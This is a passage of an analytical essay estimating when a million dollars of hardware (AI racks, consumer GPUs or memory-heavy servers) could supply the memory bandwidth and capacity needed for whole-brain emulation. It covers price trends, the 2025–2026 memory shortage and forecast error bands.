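The forecast depends on how much memory bandwidth a dollar buys, which rose little between Nvidia's last two generations of AI hardware. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra (B300) chips moves 576 terabytes per second and costs about $4 million, according to analysts cited by MPAK (2026) in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin chips and moves 1,400 terabytes per second, down from the 1,580 Nvidia specified before it lowered the memory speed, as Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the new rack costs about $9.1 million, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. On these figures, bandwidth per rack rose 2.4-fold and the price 2.3-fold, so a dollar buys only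 about 7 percent more bandwidth.

### Bandwidth per dollar since 2004

The table below divides peak bandwidth by price. For consumer cards and server processors, it uses the makers' list prices at launch. For AI accelerators, it uses the prices of complete systems, because the forecast is about a complete computer. These are Nvidia's announced prices for its DGX servers up to 2020 and the analysts' estimates for the two racks. Prices are not adjusted for inflation. The forecast's bandwidth requirement is met when the last column reaches 1.

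| Series | Year | Hardware | Price ($) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | GB/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | 2004 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 499 | 35 | 0.07 |
| | 2006 | GeForce 8800 GTX | 599 | 86 | 0.14 |
| | 2010 | GTX 580 | 499 | 192 | 0.39 |
| | 2013 | GTX 780 Ti | 699 | 336 | 0.48 |
| | 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti | 699 | 484 | 0.69 |
| | 2020 | RTX 3090 | 1,499 | 936 | 0.62 |
| | 2022 | RTX 4090 | 1,599 | 1,008 | 0.63 |
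| | 2025 | RTX 5090 | 1,999 | 1,792 | 0.90 |
| AI system | 2016 | DGX-1, 8 P100s | 129,000 | 5,860 | 0.045 |
| | 2017 | DGX-1, 8 V100s | 149,000 | 7,200 | 0.048 |
| | 2020 | DGX A100, 8 A100s | 199,000 | 12,440 | 0.063 |
| | 2025 | Blackwell Ultra rack | 4 million | 576,000 | 0.14 |
| | 2026 | Vera Rubin rack | 9.1 million | 1,400,000 | 0.15 |
| Server processor | 2009 | Xeon X5570 | 1,386 | 32 | 0.023 |
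| | 2012 | Xeon E5-2690 | 2,057 | 51 | 0.025 |
| | 2017 | EPYC 7601 | 4,200 | 171 | 0.041 |
| | 2022 | EPYC 9654 | 11,805 | 461 | 0.039 |
| | 2024 | Xeon 6980P | 17,800 | 614 | 0.034 |

Exponential fits give doubling times for bandwidth per dollar of 6.6 years for consumer cards, 5.4 years for AI systems and 21 years for server processors. All three are much longer than the doubling times for bandwidth per device. Consumer cards improved more than fivefold between 2004 and 2010, but a fit from 2010 onwards gives a doubling time of about 15 years. A dollar spent on the best card bought slightly less bandwidth in 2020 and 2022 than in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 8 percent a year for Nvidia's data-centre processors corresponds to a doubling time of 9 to 14 years.

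The server series understates the bandwidth a dollar buys because it uses the top processor in each family. Those processors are expensive mainly because they have many cores, which a brain model hardly needs. AMD's 32-core EPYC 9334 has the same twelve memory channels as the 96-core EPYC 9654 and cost $2,990 at launch, a quarter of the 9654's price. Intel also cut the price of the Xeon 6980P by 30 percent within months. But the processor's price excludes the memory modules, which in 2026 cost several times as much as the processor.

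The RTX 5090 nearly meets the forecast's condition. At its list price, a million dollars buys 500 cards with a combined bandwidth of 896 terabytes per second. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the forecast would have been about right in 2025. But the 500 cards hold only 16 terabytes of memory, and the million dollars doesn't cover the computers needed to run them.

### How uncertain accelerator prices are

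Nvidia doesn't publish prices for its racks. MPAK reports estimates of $6 million to $9 million for the Rubin rack. Using the lowest figure would shorten the doubling time for AI systems from 5.4 years to 4.5. The spread is wider for the next generation, Rubin Ultra. MPAK gives about $21 million for a rack. *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of $41.6 million for one version, the Kyber NVL144. The two estimates may be for different configurations. Nvidia has delayed the Kyber rack by a year.

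Some of the disagreement comes from memory. Stanford's *Memory Prices* explains that manufacturers sell HBM to accelerator makers under confidential contracts, and that it has no public market price. Bernstein thinks HBM4 cost about $17 per gigabyte in mid-2026 and will cost about $53 by the time Nvidia ships Rubin racks in large numbers in 2027. The market researcher TrendForce expects $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

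For a rack with 20.7 terabytes of HBM, the difference between $24 and $53 per gigabyte comes to about $600,000, or 7 percent of Bernstein's total. The processors matter more, since Bernstein assumes $55,000 for each Rubin chip, or nearly $4 million per rack. Nvidia can set that price largely as it likes while demand exceeds supply. Buyers may also get less memory than they expected. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) cites a report by GF Securities that Nvidia was reducing the Rubin rack's memory capacity to nearly halve the associated cost.

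### Sixty years of cheaper memory

The price of memory has a much longer record. Bergal (2020), writing for AI Impacts, used two data sets. The first is a list of advertised prices from 1957 to 2018, collected by the computer scientist John McCallum, whose earliest entries are for kinds of memory that preceded DRAM. The second comes from a graph by the market research firm Objective Analysis and covers 1991 to 2019. The price per gigabyte fell 36 percent a year in McCallum's data, or a factor of ten every 5.1 years, and 33 percent a year in the other. Bergal points out that the two may share a source, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

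A gigabyte of memory cost about $100,000 in 1990, $1,000 in 2000 and $20 at the start of 2010. After that the decline slowed to 15 percent a year in McCallum's data and 12 percent in Objective Analysis's, so a tenfold fall would take 14 to 18 years instead of five. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap had assumed a tenfold fall every 4.8 years, which was a fair reading of the data in 2008 but far too fast for the decade that followed.

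DDR5 prices were lowest in 2025. MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker* recorded $130.99 for a 64-gigabyte desktop kit in May of that year, or about $2 per gigabyte. At that price, a petabyte of memory alone would have cost $2 million, twice the budget of the million-dollar machine. By October 2026 the same kit cost $1,245, or $19.45 per gigabyte, roughly what memory had cost sixteen years earlier.

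### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Large companies buy memory at contract prices, which suppliers renegotiate every quarter and TrendForce tracks. Server DRAM prices rose 53 to 58 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 88 to 93 percent for the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected that conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would rise 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter. The increases then shrank to 13 to 18 percent for server DRAM in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), and 10 to 15 percent for conventional DRAM in the fourth.

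Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives a sixfold increase in five quarters. The figure is rough because most of the numbers are forecasts rather than final prices, and they mix two categories. But it agrees with the retail market, where the Crucial kit's October price was nearly seven times its 2025 median of $184.

The cause is demand from AI companies. An AI server with eight accelerators contains about 1.6 terabytes of HBM and 3 terabytes of DDR5, while a typical server without accelerators has less than one terabyte of DRAM, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI*. Making more HBM can also reduce the supply of ordinary memory, because manufacturers make all DRAM on the same kind of silicon wafer and a gigabyte of HBM can take up to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5.

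The shortfall behind the price rise was small. Pant's *Forecast* (2026), a Gartner analysis, projected that prices would rise 125 percent in 2026 with supply only 6.3 percent below demand. Cloud companies evidently prefer paying more to buying less, so phone and PC makers have had to buy less instead. DRAM and flash make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their share will reach 68 percent in 2027.

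How long the shortage lasts matters a great deal to a forecast that ends in 2030. In August 2026 Kwak Noh-Jung, chief executive of SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, said he expected it to last through the end of 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*). The chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent company, had given a reason in March, saying that wafer supply was more than 20 percent short of demand and that getting more takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). SK Hynix repeated its warning in October, by which time it had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

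A memory maker has an interest in persuading customers to sign such agreements now. Investors seem less sure, and Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak on fears that AI spending would slow. TrendForce, which doesn't sell memory, expects quarterly price increases to shrink during 2027, from 5–10 percent at the start of the year to 0–5 percent at the end. Conventional DRAM would still be about 20 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. According to Pritchard (2026) in *RAM Prices in 2027*, contract prices would then fall in 2028. Both views could be right, since prices can ease from an extreme level while supply remains tight.

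### A million dollars of AI accelerators

At Bernstein's price, a million dollars buys about a ninth of a Vera Rubin rack, or eight Rubin chips with their share of the rest of the rack. Together, the chips have 154 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 2.3 terabytes of HBM. The reference case needs 6.5 times that bandwidth and about 440 times that capacity.

The older Blackwell Ultra rack is the better buy for this purpose. Both racks hold 20.7 terabytes, because Nvidia put 288 gigabytes on each chip in both generations, but the older one costs less than half as much. A million dollars buys a quarter of the older rack, which provides 144 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 5.2 terabytes of memory, still only about 1/190 of the memory needed.

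Holding the reference case in HBM takes 49 racks of either kind, which would cost about $446 million for Vera Rubin or $196 million for Blackwell Ultra. Bernstein's price includes about $1.3 million per rack for networking, so the total already covers most of the links. It also includes about $1.3 million per rack for solid-state drives, which an emulation could largely do without. Leaving them out would lower the Vera Rubin total to about $383 million. Supermicro, a server maker that began shipping Vera Rubin racks in September 2026, has a standard design with 16 of them and 331 terabytes of HBM (Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*). That design would hold a third of the reference case.

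About 70 percent of one Vera Rubin rack moves a petabyte per second, so an estimate based on bandwidth alone would put the price at $6.5 million, almost 70 times too low.

The designers could reduce the cost by also storing synapses in the rack's ordinary memory. Each Vera Rubin rack has 36 conventional processors, which share up to 54 terabytes of low-power DRAM in Nvidia's original specification. With both kinds of memory, 14 racks would hold a petabyte and cost about $127 million. Their ordinary memory moves roughly 600 terabytes per second but would hold more than 700 terabytes of synapses, so the program would have to keep the busiest synapses in HBM. Three of the delayed Kyber racks, with 340 terabytes each, would also hold a petabyte, for $125 million.

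### A million dollars of ordinary servers

A petabyte of server memory is about 15,600 modules of 64 gigabytes. Counterpoint Research put the contract price of such a module at $927 in the first quarter of 2026 and expected about $1,500 in the third. Adding the increase TrendForce forecast for the fourth quarter gives roughly $1,700, or $27 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory alone would cost $26.6 million.

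A server with two twelve-channel processors takes 24 of these modules, so the machine needs 651 servers. If each server costs $10,000 without memory, including about $6,000 for its two 32-core processors, and its network connection adds $1,500, the total with memory is $52,300 per server and $34 million for the machine. Memory accounts for nearly four-fifths of that total.

At DDR5-4800 speed, the 15,600 modules move 600 terabytes per second, less than the reference case requires. Using 32-gigabyte modules instead would raise the bandwidth to 1.2 petabytes per second but double the number of servers. If each smaller module cost half as much, that machine would cost about $42 million. Larger modules would lower the bandwidth and cost more per gigabyte. A 256-gigabyte module sells for around $19,000, or $74 per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron announces 512GB DDR5-9200 memory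 modules with 16W power draw*.

The next table compares what a million dollars buys in each case. "Short by" is the factor by which the machine would have to improve to meet the reference case. The consumer-card row uses the list price and leaves out the cost of the computers that would hold the cards.

| Hardware | Bandwidth for $1 million | Short by | Memory for $1 million | Short by | Price of 1 PB |
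|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin racks, HBM only | 154 TB/s | 6.5 | 2.3 TB | 440 | $446 million |
| Blackwell Ultra racks, HBM only | 144 TB/s | 7 | 5.2 TB | 190 | $196 million |
| Servers, 64 GB modules | 18 TB/s | 57 | 29 TB | 34 | $34 million |
| Servers, 32 GB modules | 29 TB/s | 35 | 24 TB | 42 | $42 million |
| RTX 5090 cards | 896 TB/s | 1.1 | 16 TB | 62 | $62 million |

Ordinary servers are the cheapest way to hold the reference case, and about $40 million is a reasonable price for the whole machine in late 2026. That estimate could easily be too low, because it assumes eight bytes per synapse, well-placed records and contract prices. A program that scattered its reads as badly as NEST does could need ten times as many processors. Nearly half of the memory sold in late 2026 falls under price limits in long-term agreements, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство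 на рынке памяти*, and someone building a single machine is unlikely to have such an agreement.

The shortage accounts for only part of the gap. If memory prices fell to a sixth of their late-2026 level, about where they stood before the increases began, the machine with 64-gigabyte modules would still cost $12 million and the one with 32-gigabyte modules $19 million. Most of that would be for servers and processors, which alone would cost more than the budget.

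### Cheaper routes

#### Consumer cards

At list price, consumer cards offer almost six times as much bandwidth per dollar as a Vera Rubin rack. But holding the reference case in memory takes 31,250 RTX 5090s and, with eight cards per host computer, about 3,900 hosts. At $10,000 each, the hosts would add $39 million, for a total of about $100 million. Shops often charged well above list price in 2025, and the cards also use DRAM, so the shortage affects them.

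The buyer would also give up the fast direct links that Nvidia builds into its data-centre chips, so every spike that leaves a card would have to pass through the host. Nvidia's software licence restricts the use of consumer cards in data centres. The cards draw up to 575 watts each, so together they could draw 18 megawatts. Consumer cards make more sense for versions of the emulation that need a lot of bandwidth and little memory, such as a clock-driven model of a small part of the brain.

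#### Second-hand parts

The reference case needs 12,500 H100s for memory capacity, so a $1 million budget would cover the chips only if used H100s cost $80 or less each, and at $80 nothing would be left for servers. If bandwidth were the only limit, 300 H100s would be enough, and the buyer could pay $3,300 for each. Used H100s might fall to $3,300 within several years, but $80 is close to scrap value.

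Old server memory looks more promising. A used 64-gigabyte module of DDR4, the previous standard, moves at most 25.6 gigabytes per second, two-thirds as much as DDR5-4800, and it works only in older servers, which are also cheap second-hand. At $64 per module, a petabyte would still use up the whole million dollars. Used parts come without a warranty, and in a machine with 15,600 modules some would fail regularly, but a real-time emulation can't simply pause while they are replaced.

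The supply of used parts also depends on when the cloud companies sell. Bernstein assumes that companies depreciate servers and network equipment over four to six years, so Blackwell hardware bought in 2025 would come onto the market between 2029 and 2031. Owners have good reason to keep their machines longer while new memory is scarce.

#### Renting

Renting avoids paying for the whole machine. Spread over five years of continuous use, a $42 million machine costs about $950 an hour before electricity and the owner's profit, so a million dollars would pay for at most 44 days. Renting accelerators would cost much more. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, the 12,500 needed for the reference case would cost $25,000 an hour, and a million dollars would last 40 hours.

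Renting hardware could be a sensible way to find out whether an emulation works. Between sessions, the owner could save its state cheaply on discs. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* used a price of $30 per terabyte in an old estimate. At that price, a petabyte costs $30,000, and the same amount of server memory costs almost 900 times as much. Solid-state drives would load the state back faster, but 卜 reports that the price of flash rose more than elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026. An emulated person who ran for 44 days on rented hardware would then have to stay paused until somebody paid for more time.

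## How the trend becomes a date and how wide the error is

The forecast's fourth premise turns a growth rate into a year. One formula does this:

Year = base year + doubling time × log₂(bandwidth required ÷ (budget × bandwidth per dollar in the base year))

Multiplying the budget by the bandwidth per dollar gives the bandwidth the money buys in the base year. Dividing the required bandwidth by that figure gives the shortfall, the factor by which bandwidth per dollar still has to improve. The base-2 logarithm of the shortfall is the number of doublings needed, so an eightfold shortfall takes three doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the number of years after the base year. If the money already buys more than the required bandwidth, the logarithm is negative and the formula gives a date before the base year.

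Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the same method to computing power. He looked for the year in which the budget multiplied by computing power per dollar reaches the amount needed to emulate a brain. He credits the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord.

To find the doubling time, the forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of bandwidth per dollar for each machine, plots it against the year of sale and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is one divided by the slope. For the five AI systems sold between 2016 and 2026, the slope is 0.186, which gives a doubling time of 5.4 years. The data follow a straight line only if bandwidth per dollar grows by the same percentage every year, which is the forecast's third premise.

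### The dates for the reference case

Running the reference case on a million-dollar budget requires a million gigabytes per second, or 1 gigabyte per second per dollar. A Vera Rubin rack provides 0.154 in 2026, so bandwidth per dollar must rise by a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. At 5.4 years per doubling, that takes 14.6 years, until about 2041. Among consumer cards, the RTX 5090 provided 0.90 gigabytes per second per dollar in 2025, so the required increase is only a factor of 1.1. At the consumer cards' doubling time of 6.6 years, the date is 2026.

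The same formula works for memory capacity, with gigabytes in place of gigabytes per second. The machine needs enough capacity and enough bandwidth, so its date is the later of the two results. Both calculations must use the same kind of hardware, because a buyer can't combine the bandwidth of a graphics card with the memory price of a server.

| Hardware | Base year | Bandwidth short by | Doubling time (years) | Bandwidth date | Capacity short by | Doubling time (years) | Capacity date |
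|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | 2025 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 2026 | 62 | 4.2 | 2050 |
| Vera Rubin racks | 2026 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 2041 | 440 | 5.0 | 2070 |
| Servers, 32 GB modules | 2026 | 35 | 4.3–5.4 | 2048–2054 | 42 | 4.3–5.4 | 2049–2055 |

The best estimate for the reference case is therefore around 2050, whether the buyer chooses consumer cards or servers. Capacity sets the date in every row. Sandberg left storage out of his 2014 model because he thought storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing power.

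Two of these rows are probably optimistic. The doubling time for consumer cards' capacity is an average since 2004, but a dollar bought almost exactly as much graphics memory in 2025 as in 2017. That row also leaves out the host computers. For servers, the calculation assumes that the whole machine gets 12 to 15 percent cheaper a year, as memory did in the 2010s. More than a third of the machine's price is for processors, boards and network links, which may not get cheaper that fast. But if memory again got ten times cheaper every five years, as it did before 2010, the server date would be 2034.

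The formula can reproduce the forecast's own window of 2025 to 2030. In 2020 Nvidia's DGX A100 provided one-sixteenth of a gigabyte per second per dollar, four doublings short of the target. A doubling time of 2.5 years, the rate at which the best AI accelerators have gained bandwidth per device, gives 2030. A doubling time of 1.26 years, which Gholami and colleagues found for arithmetic speed, gives 2025. Neither figure measures how fast bandwidth has become cheaper. At a doubling time of 2.5 years, a dollar would have bought 0.33 gigabytes per second by 2026, more than twice what the Vera Rubin rack provides.

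### How the date moves with the inputs

A tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by 9.8 years if bandwidth per dollar grows by a factor of 1.6 every two years, which is Gholami and colleagues' rate for memory bandwidth per device. The delay is 4.2 years at their rate for arithmetic (a factor of 3.0 every two years) and 13.7 years at their rate for interconnect (a factor of 1.4). At the 5.4-year doubling time based on actual AI system prices, the delay is 18 years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

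A tenfold larger budget brings the date forward by the same amount. Running the emulation at a tenth of real-time speed does too, but only for the date when bandwidth is sufficient. At that speed, a million dollars' worth of Vera Rubin hardware already has enough bandwidth for the reference case.

The next table applies four growth rates to five versions of the emulation, starting from the Vera Rubin price in 2026. The dates are for bandwidth alone.

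| Requirement | 3.0× every two years | 1.6× every two years | 1.4× every two years | Doubling every 5.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variant, 0.6 PB/s | 2028 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| Reference case, 1 PB/s | 2029 | 2034 | 2037 | 2041 |
| High variant with learning, 17 PB/s | 2035 | 2046 | 2054 | 2063 |
| Five compartments, one step per load, 146 PB/s | 2038 | 2055 | 2067 | 2079 |
| Clock-driven synapses, 0.1 ms steps, 8,000 PB/s | 2046 | 2072 | 2091 | 2111 |

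Only two combinations fall between 2025 and 2030, the low variant and the reference case at the fastest rate. That rate is wrong for memory bandwidth, which rose about fourfold from Nvidia's A100 to its B200 while arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A million dollars' worth of racks would reach a petabyte per second by 2030 only if bandwidth per dollar doubled every year and a half. If it keeps doubling every 5.4 years, the forecast is right only for an emulation that needs at most 0.26 petabytes per second. The low variant would meet that limit if the chips held all of the neuron states, since its synapses produce only 0.04 petabytes per second.

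The starting price matters as much as the growth rate. If the forecast starts from the RTX 5090 instead of the rack, the low variant and the reference case meet the 2030 deadline at every growth rate in the table, and the high variant barely meets it at the fastest rate. A forecaster who considers only bandwidth and only the cheapest card can therefore defend the window without assuming unusual growth.

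Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate slower growth for Nvidia's data-centre processors, 5 to 8 percent a year, which would put the reference case's bandwidth date for racks between 2050 and 2064.

### An error band from past forecasts

The fitted line doesn't show how far the date might be off. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly forecasts of this kind go wrong. Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost:

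y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts where the last one ended, so shocks have a permanent effect. By contrast, in the usual model of a straight line with scatter around it, the cost tends to return to the line after a bad year.

To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the drift, estimated from the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error is:

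K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster because the same error recurs in every year of the forecast. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is larger.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from Japanese beer and aluminium to transistors and DNA sequencing. For every past year the data allowed, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

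They explain the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, in a proportion θ. The expected squared error then becomes:

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 fits the errors well at nearly every horizon. The test slightly favors the method because Farmer and Lafond first dropped 13 technologies that had shown no significant improvement. At long horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

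#### Bandwidth

There are only five prices for AI systems, too few to measure K directly. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. A doubling time of 5.4 years means the logarithm improves by 0.128 a year, which makes K about 0.12. With ten years of data and a horizon of 14.6 years, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 0.94, or a factor of 2.6 in price.

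One standard deviation either side of 2041 runs from 2035 to 2053. The 95 percent band runs from 2033 to some time after 2100. It extends further after 2041 than before it because the error grows with time, and a slower trend leaves more time for it to grow. On these figures, the chance that a million dollars' worth of AI racks will move a petabyte per second by 2030 is less than 1 percent.

#### Capacity

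For DRAM, one of the 53 technologies, the drift over 37 years was −0.45, a fall of 36 percent a year, and K was 0.38. Bergal found the same rate of decline in McCallum's price list.

Memory prices since 2010 are a hard test of those figures. Memory cost about $20 per gigabyte at the start of 2010, and 15 more years of the same drift would have brought it to about two cents. The actual price in 2025 was about $2, which is 85 times the forecast but still just within the 95 percent band. By October 2026 the forecast would have been one cent, but the price was over $19, three standard deviations higher and outside a band that already looked too wide to be useful.

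The server machine's price has to fall 42-fold in about four years to reach a million dollars by 2030. The chance of that is about 3 percent if the price of the whole machine follows DRAM's long-run drift, and well under 1 percent if it follows the slower drift of the 2010s. If memory returned immediately to its price before the shortage, the machine would still be 19 times too expensive, and the chances would be about 13 percent with the long-run drift and 1 percent with the 2010s drift.

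### Time or production

Farmer and Lafond's model assumes that costs fall with time, regardless of what anyone does. The main alternative is that they fall with experience. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two, along with several other formulas, on data for 62 technologies. In that paper, "Moore's law" means that a cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

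Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only narrowly, because the cumulative production of most goods grows exponentially. If the total made doubles every three years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling and a 20 percent fall every three years are the same forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They showed that Wright's law can do much better only if production growth fluctuates a lot, which it seldom does.

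AI hardware may be an exception, because its production has grown too fast to keep up the pace for long. On Epoch AI's figures, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. If bandwidth per dollar doubles every 5.4 years, each doubling of the total has cut the price of bandwidth by only about 6 percent. This figure is rough because the two growth rates cover different years. If the total slowed to one doubling a year, the rack's bandwidth date would move from 2041 to about 2056 under Wright's law but stay at 2041 under Moore's law.

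Neither law predicted that memory prices would rise several-fold in 2026 while makers produced more memory than ever. Both describe production costs and are based mostly on cost data, but in a shortage the price also includes a large profit for the seller. Wright's law suggests that experience from the current boom will make memory cheaper once supply catches up, but the record so far suggests the saving will be small, at 6 percent per doubling of cumulative production.

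### Objections to the inputs

The formula shows how much each weak input matters, because an error of a given factor always shifts the date by the same number of years.

#### Peak speed

The dates above assume peak bandwidth, which no program sustains. At a 5.4-year doubling time, correcting for this makes the dates one or two years later if reads are well ordered, and more than eight years later if scattered reads leave only a third of the peak useful. A commenter on *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi* makes a similar objection to advertised arithmetic speeds, which a graphics card reaches only when multiplying dense matrices.

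One reply to the objection is that the correction shifts the date once and doesn't compound. A stronger reply is that enough AI racks to hold the reference case in memory could run it even if most of their bandwidth were wasted. The objection still applies to servers, where bandwidth and capacity are nearly balanced.

#### Device trends in place of prices

Replacing the 5.4-year doubling time with Gholami and colleagues' growth rate of 1.6 times every two years moves the rack date from 2041 to 2034. Most optimistic versions of the forecast use this faster rate, which is a serious error because each new generation of accelerators has also been more expensive.

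Competition might reduce Nvidia's profit, which plausibly makes up much of the price, but a profit margin can fall only so far. The reduction would therefore be a single gain, not the new growth rate that someone defending the faster rate would need. If rivals halved the price of a rack, the bandwidth date would come one doubling time earlier, in about 2035.

#### Changes of memory type

Gholami and colleagues fitted one line through both GDDR and HBM, so their trend includes the jump between the two as if it were ordinary growth. They found a hundredfold increase over 20 years, or a doubling every 3.0 years. Removing a jump as large as Nvidia's in 2016 lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 years and makes the rack date less than two years later. The prices of AI systems used earlier all come from machines with HBM, so the switch from GDDR doesn't affect them.

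It isn't clear that forecasters should remove the jump. Memory makers will presumably introduce other types of memory, so a long record that includes a few such changes may be a fairer guide. Splitting the series also gives forecasters a lot of freedom, and Sandberg warns in his 2014 paper that they can always put a break near the end of the data and get nearly any rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond handle this better by keeping such jumps in the data, which widens their error ranges.

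#### The shortage

A forecast that starts from October 2026 treats a sixfold price rise as permanent, as a random walk does, whereas a fitted line would treat most of the rise as temporary. Starting the server calculation from 2025, with memory at its earlier price, gives 2043 to 2048 instead of 2049 to 2055. The shortage therefore delays the date by about six or seven years if prices never return to their earlier trend.

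Solar panels are an encouraging precedent for extrapolating a price trend. When Nagy and colleagues made their forecast, the cost of solar power had been rising for some years, partly because materials had become expensive, but their fitted line implied an immediate drop. By 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, panels cost 82 cents per watt and had fallen by about 10 percent a year on average since 1980. Disc storage is a discouraging precedent, because AI Impacts found that its price had long fallen tenfold every 4.6 years but barely moved between 2011 and 2015.

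The size of the shock also calls the error band into question. On Farmer and Lafond's figures for DRAM, a sixfold price rise in five quarters is more than four standard deviations from the trend, which should almost never happen. They looked for such extreme shocks across their 53 technologies and found little evidence of them. Memory prices may be more prone to them than the prices of most technologies, in which case the bands above are too narrow in both directions.

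#### New kinds of memory

One of several new designs could beat the trend. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) lists successors to HBM and combinations of memory with flash, and calls 3D integration essential to easing the memory wall. A trend line can't predict when such a change will happen, so the possibility of a new design is the best reason to keep some probability on early dates.

However, many of the new designs mainly increase bandwidth, while capacity is the tighter limit. Each Groq chip replaces HBM with a few hundred megabytes of fast on-chip memory that moves about 80 terabytes per second. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of such memory and petabytes per second of bandwidth. One wafer has all the bandwidth that the reference case needs, but it would take tens of thousands of wafers to hold the synapses. Processing data inside memory chips also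 mainly raises effective bandwidth.

High-bandwidth flash is the design most likely to bring the date forward, because it would add capacity. A machine with 2,000 stacks and fixed synapses would cost no more than a million dollars if each stack, including its share of the processors, links and cabinets, cost at most $500, or about one dollar per gigabyte.

### Level of detail matters more than the trend

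For the reference case, the four growth rates in the sensitivity table give dates from 2029 to 2041, a spread of 12 years. Changing the level of detail moves the date much further. At the 5.4-year doubling time, the bandwidth date for point neurons is 2041. Neurons with five compartments, programmed efficiently, need about 20 petabytes per second, which moves the date to 2064. With 500 compartments, they need 1,400 petabytes per second, and the date is 2097.

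The memory capacity required depends less on this kind of detail, because synapses account for most of the data. An emulation that needs 3 petabytes instead of 1 becomes affordable on servers seven to nine years later. One with 50,000 parameters per neuron needs about 17 petabytes, and the delay would be 17 to 22 years. Going from level 4 to level 6 on the 2008 roadmap's scale adds at least 28 years. The roadmap's full range of storage requirements covers about 41 doublings, which would take 175 to 220 years at the rates of the 2010s, too long for any extrapolation to be of much use.

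Narrower ranges exist, but for a different question. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for a brain's computation, but only as a convenient unit for comparing computers with brains, and it explicitly excludes emulation. The paper treats the uncertainty as irreducible because there is no canonical answer to how much a brain computes. Even this hundredfold range corresponds to 36 years at a 5.4-year doubling time.

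Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, writes that assuming some number of operations per second and then working out the energy a simulated brain would use "will give you any answer you want". The same is true of a purchase price. With the same facts about computer hardware, a forecaster can choose point neurons to have the machine arrive by 2030, or 500 compartments to have it arrive next century.

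The two uncertainties also multiply, because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. An error in the trend therefore matters more when the requirement is large. If the true doubling time is 6.4 years instead of 5.4, the bandwidth date for point neurons is less than three years later, but the date for 500 compartments is 13 years later. Sandberg's 2014 model shows this on a larger scale. It samples the level of detail at random, usually somewhere near detailed electrophysiology, and its median date for a working emulation is 2064 when computing power grows along an S-shaped curve. With a plain exponential, which misses the faster progress after 2000, the median is 2115.

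## How earlier forecasts of brain-scale hardware have fared

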